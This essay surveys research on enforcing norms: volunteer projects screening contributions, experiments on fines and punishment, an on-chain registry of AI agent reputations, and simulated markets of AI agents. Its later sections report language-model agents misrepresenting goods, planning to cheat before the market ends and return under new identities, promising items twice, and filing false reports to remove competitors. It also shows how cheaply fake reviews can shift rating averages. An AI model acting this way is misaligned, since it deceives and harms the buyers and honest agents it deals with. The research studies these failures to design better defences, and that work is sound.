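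### What honest newcomers pay

Volunteers who stop taking submissions from the public usually still accept them from people they know or who can pay. During curl's July break, a company with a support contract could still report a flaw, but a student who found one had to wait until August. Stenberg has twice decided against charging people to report flaws, partly because a fee would deter some who had found real ones.

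Identity checks also make it harder for beginners to contribute. According to Stenberg's *curl security moves again*, curl's team would like a reporting platform that can limit how often people submit and require a minimum account age. Someone with a long record would hardly notice these rules, but an honest first-timer looks the same as a banned user with a new account. Matplotlib tells contributors that it will reject low-value work it believes to be AI-generated, and a clumsy beginner may have trouble proving that they wrote theirs themselves. Curl's newer limit of two open code submissions per person affects beginners less, since few need more than two open at once.

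Automated filters apply the same tests to everyone's work. At curl, about 200 automated jobs check each code change before anyone looks at it, whether it comes from Stenberg or a stranger. But the tests don't show whether the sender understands the change, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agents have produced.

Filtering contributions can also drive people away. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues concluded in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013) that Wikipedia's stricter quality control, including semi-automated tools for rejecting edits, had made well-meaning newcomers less likely to stay. The tools helped Wikipedia handle a rapid increase in contributions but left fewer people to review edits later.

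Beginners can also join Matplotlib through a monthly meeting and a chat channel, where experienced developers help them with their first contributions. Newcomers can show that they understand their own code by discussing it there. This doesn't require a register of identities, though it does take up volunteers' time.

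## Does automated enforcement weaken people's own motives?

Software that tests code or undoes vandalism saves volunteers work, and platforms could use AI to detect and penalise many other breaches of their rules. But people may then behave differently where the software doesn't monitor them. Someone who was honest from conviction may come to see honesty as a way to avoid penalties. Economists call this motivation crowding, in which a payment, fine or control reduces people's own willingness to do right (crowding out) or increases it (crowding in).

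People may also stop reacting when others cheat, because punishing cheats now seems like the platform's job. They could still be honest themselves, so evidence on whether people follow a norm doesn't show whether they still punish others for breaking it.

### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence on compliance comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract mentioned no penalty. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The fine was small but noticeable, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

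Before the fine, the six centres each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week. The number climbed for several weeks after the announcement and averaged about 18.5 from week 9 to week 16. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but the average was still 18.7 over the last four weeks of the study. In the centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 at the beginning of the study to about 8 at the end.

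A teacher always saw which parents came late, so p was already 1 in the condition g ≤ p × L, and better detection could not have helped. The fine must have changed how parents thought about being late, and Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations of how.

One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't exploit. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. This explains why more parents came late when the fine began, but not why they kept coming late after it ended, when the teacher's time should have become a kindness again. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm to explain that, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

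The other account assumes that parents think only of their own convenience. Before the fine, they didn't know what the centre would do if they were late too often, and it might have expelled their child. When the owner introduced a small fine, parents inferred that she probably had nothing worse in mind and that lateness was not very serious. They tested this by coming late more often, and nothing else happened. Ending the fine did not bring back their old uncertainty. If this is right, the fine removed parents' fear of a worse penalty rather than their belief that they should be on time, so the study is not an example of motivation crowding. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either account.

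Another experiment favours the price account. Everyone received 60 shekels to take part and then answered questions from an IQ test. People who were promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than people who were promised nothing extra. The participants had not been fearing an unknown punishment, so the tiny payment itself seems to have changed how they saw the task.

A control can also offend people who were already behaving well, because it suggests somebody expects them to cheat. Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, cite work by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld among studies in which incentives may reduce trust between a principal and the person working for them. The day-care figures can't test this explanation, because they give only the number of late pick-ups at each centre and don't show whether the parents who became less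 punctual had previously taken the most care.

We also don't know how often small fines backfire. In later online surveys, people who imagined a similar day-care centre said a fine would make them more punctual, and they returned to their original answers once the fine ended. People may not act as they say they would, but the day-care result, though famous, needs more support. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect a large enough fine to work. They note that many American centres announce large late fees at the start of the year and seem to have few late parents.

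### When the penalties stop

*Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas* (Mekvabishvili, 2023) tested more directly what happens after a central authority stops punishing. The participants, mostly students at Tbilisi State University in Georgia, played in fixed groups of four. Each round, each player received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common fund. Every point in the fund returned 0.375 points to each member, so a player gained 0.625 points by keeping a point instead of contributing it.

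During the first ten rounds, the software inspected each person's contribution with a probability of 90%. If it found that someone had held points back, it could deduct two points for each one. The strong version did so 90% of the time, which made the average penalty for keeping a point 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 points, far more than the gain. The weak version was set to do so only 10% of the time, which made the average penalty 0.18 points, so a selfish player still did best by contributing nothing.

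People contributed an average of 18.4 points under the strong version and 16.5 under the weak one, in which the software happened never to penalise anyone. The inspections and penalties then ended without warning, and over the next ten rounds the averages fell to 8.6 and 9.3 respectively.

A control group that never faced penalties contributed about 14 points on average, and Mekvabishvili concludes that the penalties had crowded out people's own motives. But the control group played only ten rounds, and its contributions dropped sharply in the last one. They might have kept falling over another ten. The experiment clearly shows that cooperation collapsed after the penalties stopped, but it is much weaker evidence that cooperation fell below the level it would have reached without penalties.

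Mekvabishvili argues that the collapse happened because people had not learned whom to trust. People can't find out who would contribute voluntarily when everyone contributes under threat. Those who would gladly cooperate with other cooperators then become cautious, because they can't tell whether the people around them are cooperators. In Bicchieri's terms, they may still believe that people ought to contribute but no longer expect that others will.

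Contributions just after the penalties stopped fit this explanation. Of the people who had contributed at least half their points in eight or more of the ten rounds under strong enforcement, 88% still gave at least half in the first round after it ended. Most of these contributors were evidently still somewhat willing to cooperate. The group average then fell to 7.4 by the final round.

If an automated system made nearly everyone on a marketplace behave well, traders would have the same difficulty. They would know little about how their partners behave elsewhere, or how those partners would behave if the system went down.

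Other experiments found that good behaviour outlasted the penalties. Mekvabishvili cites one by Stagnaro and colleagues in which people played a game with a similar central punisher, then a different game in which they could give money to someone else. Those who had experienced effective punishment gave more. The change of game may explain the different result. People who continue the same game can see that the penalties have gone, whereas people who start a new one may carry over the habit of cooperating.

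### Less anger at free riders

Fuster and Meier tested whether people punish one another, which neither the day-care study nor Mekvabishvili's game measured. Their 136 participants at Harvard, mostly undergraduates, also played in groups of four, with 20 units each per round. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member, including the giver, so contributing it cost the giver 0.6 units.

After six rounds, the players moved to new groups for another six, in which they could also punish each other. After seeing what everyone gave, a player could spend one unit to take three away from another member. For 76 of the participants, the experimenters added a central incentive throughout. Each unit these players contributed earned them a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 20 units. A ticket was worth 0.2 units on average, so it reduced the cost of contributing a unit from 0.6 to 0.4,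 and keeping everything was still the selfish choice.

When nobody could punish, groups with tickets contributed an average of 10.3 units and groups without them 6.0. If the tickets made anyone less generous, their direct benefit outweighed that. When people could punish, groups with tickets contributed 15.0 units and groups without them 14.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The tickets weakened the punishment of free riders, meaning people who gave less than the others in their group. Free riders received an average of 4.34 punishment points in groups without tickets and 2.59 in groups with them. People punished them about as often in both conditions (76% and 71% of cases), but less harshly when there were tickets. Free riders also reacted less when there were tickets, raising their next contribution by an average of 2.0 units instead of 3.9.

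Fuster and Meier considered three things that might make people angry at a free rider: the selfishness, the harm to the group, and the free rider's advantage over those who contribute more. Only the last explains why punishment became milder with tickets. The tickets made contributing less costly, so refusing was more selfish and should have drawn harsher punishment. Each missing unit still cost the others just as much, so anger about the harm should have left punishment unchanged. But the tickets reduced the free rider's advantage. If one person contributes 20 units and another 10, the person who gave less ends the round 10 units ahead without tickets and only 8 ahead with them.

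That lead shrank by 20%, but the extra punishment for each missing unit fell by about 31%, so the smaller lead may not fully explain the drop in punishment. Fuster and Meier also consider whether contributing felt less like a duty to the group once people earned something from it. They doubt that people punished less because they had calculated that free riders wouldn't respond, since punishment was already lower in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had seen how free riders reacted.

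Milder punishment isn't necessarily a loss. Each act of punishment cost the group four units, and average earnings, excluding the tickets' value, were about the same in both conditions. A central system can also solve second-order free-riding, since nobody has to pay to punish. But groups with tickets came to depend on an incentive that somebody had to keep paying for, whereas the threat of punishment can deter people even when nobody carries it out.

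For this reason, a decline in sanctioning could do more damage than a decline in conviction. One person's conviction restrains only that person, but the threat of sanctions also restrains people who never had any. Consider the trader whose $1,900 reputation deterred any cheating worth up to $950. Suppose a platform starts to fine cheats $500 and catches 80% of the breaches that its rules cover. Suppose also that customers react 40% less strongly to cheating, which is about how much milder punishment became in Fuster and Meier's experiment. The loss of business then falls to $1,140. For a breach covered by the rules, the trader now expects to lose

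0.5 × $1,140 + 0.8 × $500 = $970,

which is hardly more than before. For anything the rules don't cover, such as failing to warn a regular customer about a poor batch, the threat falls from $950 to $570. The fine and the detection rate are invented, and the experiment used a reward instead of a fine, but the arithmetic shows how a platform could catch most listed breaches and still make unlisted ones safer.

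### Would people treat a machine differently?

None of these experiments compared a machine with a person. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, compared the two as rule-setters. In December 2025, 977 Americans played an online game that began with 20 coins worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the player pressed a button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost the player $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

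Half the players learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half learned that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. Compliance was 64.3% with ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% with the person's. The two groups also had similar beliefs about how many others would comply and how much others would disapprove of a violation, which are Bicchieri's two expectations. Yet players felt much less close to ChatGPT (3.9 on a scale from 1 to 11) than to another user (5.7).

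People can apparently follow an AI's rule as readily as a stranger's, at least when the rule is arbitrary. But the rule also appeared in the researchers' instructions, so players in both groups may partly have been deferring to the researchers. Because there were no penalties, the experiment can't show whether people resent punishment by an AI, or whether they punish one another less when an AI punishes for them. Someone who loses income because of a program's mistake also has more reason to object than a player who waits 12 seconds for a plus sign.

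In another experiment, groups voted on whether to punish one another or have a central authority punish by rule (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017, *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*). In some versions, each report of a contribution had a 10% chance of being wrong. Voters strongly preferred whichever system had better information, but errors reduced support for peer punishment more than for central punishment.

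In later work, a computer acted as the central authority. *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2023) reports that when information is unreliable, people may prefer the computer because they are reluctant to punish in person, even if the computer makes just as many errors.

Such reluctance is reasonable. If someone watches three other people and each report has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one is wrong. A person who punishes based on these reports may hurt somebody innocent and feel responsible. If a computer decides instead, nobody in the group has to make the accusation, though the innocent are no safer if the computer relies on equally poor reports.

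This preference would matter more as agents took over more dealings, because people would often be unsure whether an agent had cheated them. They may be glad to leave the judgement to a platform's software. People would then sanction each other less, even if their motives had not changed, because they were afraid of accusing the wrong party.

### Penalties that strengthen a norm

Penalties can also make people more willing to do right. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, found that this depends on whom the punisher seems to be helping. Their online experiment put 883 participants in Britain into groups of three. One player, the chooser, could either give everyone £8 or split the money unequally, with £12 each for the chooser and another player and £6 for the third. Before the choice, a player with the power to punish could attach a £2 fee to each £12 payment. Even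 with the fee, the chooser earned more from the unequal split (£10) than from the equal one (£8).

In one version of the game, the punisher was the player who stood to get only £6, so the fee could serve the punisher's own interest. In the other version, the punisher stood to get £12 and would have to pay the fee too, so the fee could help only the third player. Choosers decided in advance what they would do with and without a fee.

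When the fee could help only the third player, the share of choosers who treated everyone equally rose from 38.5% to 55.4%. When it could help the punisher, the share barely changed, from 47.2% to 47.9%, because two opposite reactions nearly cancelled out. That fee led 14% of choosers to be fair, but another 13%, who would have been fair without it, left someone out because of it. When the fee could help only the third player, 21% became fair and only 4% reacted against it.

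The self-serving fee also made leaving someone out seem less inappropriate. Nosenzo and colleagues asked other participants to guess how most people would rate each choice on a five-point scale of appropriateness. The fair choice scored 1.76 points higher than the unfair one without a fee, but only 0.62 points higher with a self-serving fee. In the comparison involving an unselfish fee, the gap grew slightly, from 1.11 points without the fee to 1.41 with it.

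This may help explain the day-care result. Parents paid their fines to the centre's owner, and the teacher who stayed late received nothing extra, so parents could easily have seen the fine as a way for the owner to make money. Gneezy and Rustichini did not test this, though they could have by giving the money to the teacher.

Other features of a penalty matter too. A 2012 review by the economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes found that incentives can reinforce people's concern for others (crowding in) as well as replace it (crowding out). Nosenzo and colleagues cite the review's emphasis on context and the details of each institution, and point to experiments in which punishment worked better when the group chose it or when it took place in public. In Mekvabishvili's study, the experimenter imposed the penalties and players never learned whether anyone else had paid one, so the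 penalties could not show them what the group disapproved of.

Many automated penalties would share these weaknesses. If a platform quietly suspends a seller and keeps the fine, other users may never hear of it, and those who do may suspect the platform wanted the money. The platform could instead publish its decisions, pay the fines to the victims and let users vote on the rules. The experiments suggest this would help, but the punishers in Nosenzo's game were people, some of whom gave up their own money to protect a stranger. A program can't make that sacrifice, and users may find its operator's generosity less convincing.

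### From short experiments to lasting habits

All of this evidence covers short periods. The day-care study followed parents for four weeks after the fine ended. Mekvabishvili's sessions lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and Fuster and Meier's lasted about 80 minutes. Participants in Nosenzo's experiment typically finished in less than eight minutes. These studies can show how people react to a new penalty or reward, but not whether people lose the habit of sanctioning after a machine has done it for them for ten years.

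The claim that AI enforcement of a norm will make people sanction one another less is therefore still an inference. It rests on the finding that students punished free riders less when the experimenters rewarded contributions. Fuster and Meier leave fines to further research. If people are angry because free riders have an advantage, a fine should calm them as the tickets did, because it also removes some of that advantage. But a fine can also mark conduct as wrong, as the unselfish fee did in Nosenzo's game, and might then make people more willing to punish it themselves.

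Volunteers kept removing vandalism from Wikipedia when its anti-vandalism bot went down in 2011, which is some evidence that automated enforcement does not weaken people's own motives. But they had done this work without the bot until the year before. Volunteers who joined later have always had the bot, so they might respond differently to an outage today.

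## Can ratings replace gossip among AI agents?

People who no longer punish cheats themselves might leave this to their AI agents, which could check a trader's record before every deal. A reputation system is a record of past conduct, such as ratings, that strangers consult before dealing with each other. It can replace gossip only if it provides what makes gossip useful.

A rating can be harder to trust than gossip because its author may be unknown, the purchase may never have happened, and the trader it describes may already be using another name. When one baker warns another that a wholesaler underfills sacks, the listener knows the speaker and can judge whether he is careful or bears a grudge. The warning concerns flour the speaker actually bought, and the wholesaler can't quickly change his identity because he has a warehouse and is known in the town.

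### Newcomers pay their dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick study cooperation among players who can change their names at any time, for free. The players meet at random in a large population and play a prisoner's dilemma with each partner. If everyone trusted strangers, a player could cheat in every round and change names each time. Cooperation survives if established players treat newcomers badly, because a new name is then worth less than an old one with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation when players occasionally make mistakes.

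Dues raise the cost of starting again. Take the trader whose reputation brings in $100 a week, and suppose that customers give a new name no profitable business for ten weeks. With a discount factor of 0.95, those weeks are worth

100 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) ≈ $762.

If half of all breaches come to light and the trader loses $762 when caught, it has no reason to cheat for a gain of $381 or less. When a new name cost $40, cheating stopped being worthwhile only for gains of $20 or less. But an honest newcomer also loses the $762.

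An entry fee would let customers trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people who expect to trade little. Friedman and Resnick also describe free names that users can't replace, which would spare honest newcomers both the fee and the initial distrust. Someone would then have to make sure that each person gets only one name.

Software could make it easier to earn the record a new name needs before others trust it. A person can build up one or two reputations at a time, but an operator could have agents do small, honest jobs under a hundred names and keep the spare ones for later. Waiting periods would do little to stop this, but charging a fee for each name would do more.

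### A registry open to everyone

ERC-8004 is a public standard for recording agents' identities and reputations. It went live on January 29, 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company can rewrite it. Within days, it was also live on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file, which should describe what the agent does and how to reach it. Clients post scores in the reputation registry, with labels for what each score measures. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by someone who repeats the task with money at stake. By mid-May nobody had put the validation registry into use on these three blockchains. An owner can also transfer an agent's identity, along with its ratings,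 to someone else, so a cheat could take over an established name instead of building a new one.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every entry in the first two registries up to May 13, 2026, and counted 173,473 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed any service, and a listed service may not work. Of all the agents counted, 49,187 had the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

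These agents had received about 155,000 reviews. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator may review it, and an owner can get round that rule by opening another account. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. During the study, 93.8% of reviewers on Base made no payments of the kind agents there use. Some may have reviewed free services, but 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so it is hard to see what their reviewers had used.

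The scores also have no common meaning. Under the label "review", some people on Ethereum rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 of the entries above 100 were revenue figures. The standard leaves such choices open so that developers can record many kinds of information. But buyers need an agreed scale to avoid the same bad agents, much as customers need to agree on whether a hidden fee is theft.

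### A quarter of a cent for a good name

A review cost its author a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The registry's own summary is a plain average, and it accepts scores of almost any size, so one review can move any agent's average anywhere. If an agent has n reviews averaging m, a single further review brings the average to a target t if its score is

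(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One more review, with a score of about −155,000, would bring that to zero.

Capping scores at 100 would stop this trick, but most agents have so few reviews that their averages would still be easy to manipulate. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten perfect scores to reach 90, which would cost a total of 2.7 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent needs only one perfect score.

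These attacks fool only buyers who rely on the plain average of the ratings, which the ERC-8004 specification warns against. Buyers are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, or to use outside services that assess reviewers, but the study found that these services had yet to emerge. There was also little money to steal. Among Base agents whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total, though that was still 259 times the cost of a review.

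### Reviewers with the same paymaster

A new blockchain account needs somebody to send it a little currency to pay its first fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account. If the money for several reviewers led back to the same source, they flagged those reviewers as sybils, or false identities. The method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

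Linking accounts by who first funded them can err in both directions. Unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first coins from the exchange's own account. The researchers excluded automated contracts as funders but mention no such exclusion for exchanges, so the percentages may be too high. But a careful operator could escape notice by funding each account from a different source, which would make the percentages too low.

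Some of the reviewing looks suspicious. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 reviews. Nearly three-quarters of their reviews gave a score of 70, which would be odd if they were trying to promote the agents. A platform may have been scoring agents automatically, or somebody may have wanted the registry to look busy. Either way, a buyer can learn very little from those reviews.

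After the researchers removed the flagged reviews, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no ratings left. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the median change in rating was a fall of 11 points on Ethereum, a rise of 9 on BNB Smart Chain and almost zero on Base. Manipulators on Ethereum seem to have concentrated on agents that somebody might hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents there that listed a service, but only 26% of all rated agents.

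A closed marketplace could do much better. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that its operator can require verified payment details or business documents, keep the history of every account and expel people. It can also restrict reviews to customers. By design, ERC-8004 does none of this, and the data cover its first fifteen weeks, when most of the registered agents had nothing to sell. The study is strong evidence against trusting raw ratings in a registry that anyone can join for pennies, but it provides little evidence about ratings on a platform whose operator knows who the users are.

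### When a reputation is worth cashing in

Even accurate ratings may not be enough to keep agents honest. In Gatta and colleagues' model, nobody fakes a review, and an agent that cheats always loses its standing. A higher average score and a deeper record both bring an agent more business. In every period, the agent can work honestly and keep a small fee on the money it handles, or take a large share of that money and start again with an almost blank record.

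In their baseline figures, the fee is 6% and a cheat can take 70%. Starting again costs 5% of the largest possible volume of business, and a new name attracts 1% of that volume. Suppose that the best-known agent handles $1,000 a period and has a discount factor of 0.9. In a simplified case where reputations hardly change unless an agent cheats, honest work is worth

$60 / (1 − 0.9) = $600.

The agent makes $700 at once by cheating. It then pays $50 to start again under a new name, which earns it about $5 in all. That leaves it with about $655, so it cheats.

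An agent that handles only $300 a period stays honest, because its honest work is worth $180 and cheating would bring $210 − $50 + $5 = $165. The two options are equal at a volume of about $446, and above that cheating brings more. The agents with the best reputations handle the most business in this market, so they are the ones customers should worry about.

The inequality g ≤ p × L helps explain why. It treated the gain from cheating, g, as fixed, but here a better reputation raises both the gain and the loss. Let s be the share that a cheat can take, f the fee and d the discount factor. Without deposits, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

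s > f / (1 − d).

With these figures, 0.7 exceeds 0.6, so the best-known agent gains by cheating. But if agents are more patient, with d = 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.2, the best-known agent's honest work is worth $1,200, and no agent gains by cheating. Gatta and colleagues note that d is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so ratings should restrain a busy agent better than one that gets an occasional large job. The simplified case also assumes that a new name never recovers. If it could recover, the best-known agent would have even more reason to cheat.

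### Simulated sellers and buyers

An agent built on a language model does not necessarily make this calculation, so researchers have tested such agents in simulated markets. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the buyers and sellers all ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Sellers chose the quality of their goods and what to claim about it. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, then left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The platform set the prices. A seller earned $4 from honestly selling a high-quality product and $1 from honestly selling a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4.

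With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales (13%) in an average run were false. The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. Without being told to, every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when ratings no longer matter, and 63% considered returning under a new identity. Stated plans are weaker evidence than the false sales, but they match what theory predicts when identities are easy to replace.

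In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit of $8 for high-quality goods. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false, so a seller caught cheating lost $2 on the sale. False sales fell to 14 of 462, or 3%, and both sellers and buyers did better. But deposits made little difference when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war. False sales then averaged 8.0 a run with deposits and 9.8 without, and the five runs varied widely. The platform still set the prices, so the sellers were apparently reacting to the messages and not to any change in the profit from cheating.

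These agents could have gossiped too, because the simulation lets buyers message each other. Lei and colleagues used the message channels mainly to pressure sellers, so their experiment doesn't show what warnings between buyers would add to ratings.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in simulated markets for second-hand goods. The researchers ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. They then had one of five models control 20 agents in each market for another week, with instructions to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. All five models still tried to promise one item to several buyers, 71 times in total. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, the number of deals rose by about a third and the number of double promises by half. The platform doesn't reserve an item once a seller has accepted an offer, so some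 of these double promises were probably careless, though that might not matter to a disappointed buyer.

Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of these agents' sales were of items that were unavailable or in worse condition than the agents had claimed. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4% overall. The share was 55.5% for GPT-5.4 but only 16.2% for GPT-5.5, so a trader's honesty depended heavily on its model. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from goods the sellers had never owned.

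Buyers' agents made mistakes as well. In 188 deals under ordinary instructions, the buyer's or seller's agent tried to close before the delivery date or before the buyer had inspected the item. Inspection would rarely have exposed a lie anyway, because the simulator almost always returned a quality within the range the seller had claimed.

In the three 30-day markets, agents made 282 claims about their own reputations that the platform's records did not support, and no recipient acted on any of them. Wang and colleagues gave every market ratings and profiles that anyone could look up, which may have helped. They had no market without ratings for comparison, so nobody can tell how much cheating the ratings prevented.

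### What repairs would cost an attacker

Designers can make false ratings more expensive by capping scores. With a cap of 100, the owner of the agent on Base with ten reviews averaging 80 would need ten fake reviews to reach 90, at a total cost of 2.7 cents.

ERC-8004 already lets reviewers attach proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, flagged accounts wrote 92.6% of the reviews with such proof, the same share as for reviews with no evidence of a transaction. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every review refer to a verifiable payment or task. Even under that rule, if a job costs $1, an agent could pay a rival $2 for two jobs and score both zero, lowering the rival's average from 80 to 67.

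Praising one's own agent would remain cheaper, because the owner can hire it through other accounts and get the money back, less any fees. If fees take 5%, the ten reviews cost about 50 cents. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a proposed standard called ERC-8183 that would hold a client's money until an evaluator decides whether the agent has done the job. An independent evaluator would make it harder to pass off invented jobs as real, but the owner might control the evaluator too.

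Another fix is to weight each review by its author's record. If a new reviewer counts for a tenth of an established one, the owner needs 100 fake reviews instead of ten. Those reviews cost 27 cents without proof of payment and about $5 with it. Xiong and colleagues would also limit how much any one reviewer can contribute, since a single account on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. They would set a similar limit for each group of accounts with a common funder, so the owner would need many separate sources of money. Patient attackers could still build up their reviewers' records in advance, and an honest first-time reviewer would have little influence.

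Reviewers could also put down a deposit that they lose if someone proves a review false. With a $5 deposit per review and a 20% chance of exposure, the owner would need $50 up front to post ten fake reviews and would lose $10 on average.

The prices, fees and probabilities in these examples are invented, but none of the resulting amounts would deter an owner who expects to steal $700. Xiong and colleagues therefore want the cost of influencing a score to grow with the amount of business that depends on that score.

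A seller's deposit can grow in the same way. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, suppose the agent handling $1,000 a period must deposit 10% of that, and tying up the money costs it 3% of the deposit each period. Honest work is now worth $570. If the agent cheats, it gains $700, loses its $100 deposit, pays $50 to restart, and earns $5 under its new name, for a total of $555. The agent therefore stays honest, by a margin of $15.

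A deposit deters cheating only if someone can prove the seller cheated. In the simulated market with $8 deposits, a seller who backed a false claim earned $6 if nobody challenged it and lost $2 if somebody did. An honest sale earned $4, so cheating paid less on average once buyers successfully challenged more than a quarter of false claims. The simulation revealed the true quality of every purchase. In a real market, buyers and sellers may disagree about quality, and a buyer may lie to collect the deposit.

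Deposits also cost honest sellers money. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit never leads an honest agent to work harder and can lead it to put in less effort, because the cost of tying up the money makes extra business less profitable. Customers may therefore be safer from theft but get slightly worse service.

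## Can AI agents enforce norms on one another?

Ratings and deposits keep sellers honest only if somebody notices and reports cheating. People used to do this while they traded, and AI agents could now do it for them. Agents are in some ways better placed to do it, because they could read every message in a market and refuse a cheat's next order within a second.

To enforce a norm, an agent must spot a breach, take on the burden of responding to it, and share the community's view of what is wrong. An agent might manage one of these and fail at the others, and most experiments test only one at a time.

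### Reporting a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report one another in three simulated settings, each lasting 15 rounds. In the advertising setting, each agent wrote posts to promote a product, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite post each round. In the chatbot setting, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users picked the better answer. In the fishery, agents chose how many fish to take from a shared lake. The stock regrew each round but collapsed permanently if they took too many. Every agent received written rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries.

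Ye and Steinhardt tried to make half of the agents misbehave by fine-tuning a language model, or training it further, on bad advice and insecure computer code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The other half ran on a copy of the original model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. None of this training concerned advertising, fishing or reports, and all the agents had instructions to follow the rules.

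The simplest enforcement rule removed any agent that another agent reported, and a removed agent earned nothing more. The bad agents broke the written rules more often than the good ones, for instance by inventing product claims. They also filed false reports against competitors. One noted in its reasoning that another agent's product competed with its own and that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the advertising and chatbot settings, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Agents built from a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

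In the fishery, by contrast, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. Advertisers all compete for the same 64 votes, so removing an honest rival helps as much as removing a dishonest one. In a shared lake, though, the agent that overfishes does the most harm to the others, so it is the most useful one to report. The agents could also see one another's catches, which must have made accurate reporting easier.

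Ye and Steinhardt also tried bad agents with no special training, only instructions to win at any cost. In the fishery, these agents reported others indiscriminately, and most of the population was gone within three rounds. Agents can act immediately on false accusations as easily as on true ones.

### Making false reports expensive

An obvious fix is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model for this, because running a large one on every report would cost too much. The same expense would limit any plan to have capable agents read everything in a market. Checking helped, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another in the next round. Removing such agents stopped this, but it punished an honest mistake as harshly as repeated, deliberate lying.

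Their best mechanism gives each agent a reliability score instead. If an agent has filed v reports that a check confirmed and f that a check rejected, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to a running total of suspicion against the target. Once that total reaches 2/3, the small model compares the target's last three rounds with the rules. If it confirms a violation, the target is removed and every agent that contributed to the total gains credit. If it doesn't, those agents lose credit and the total returns to zero.

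A new agent can thus trigger a check alone. After one false report, its score is 2/6, or 1/3, so it needs a second report to trigger another check. After two, its score is 1/6. Trust gets harder to rebuild because the penalties escalate. An agent needs 6 confirmed reports to return to 2/3 after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. With this escalation and the extra weight on false reports, an agent that files 300 reports can make at most 9 of them false without ever falling below 2/3. Without these two rules, it could make 100 of them false.

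The table shows how well each rule distinguished violators from compliant agents. A rule that scores 1 does no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The last column gives each rule's lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| Rule | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
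| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
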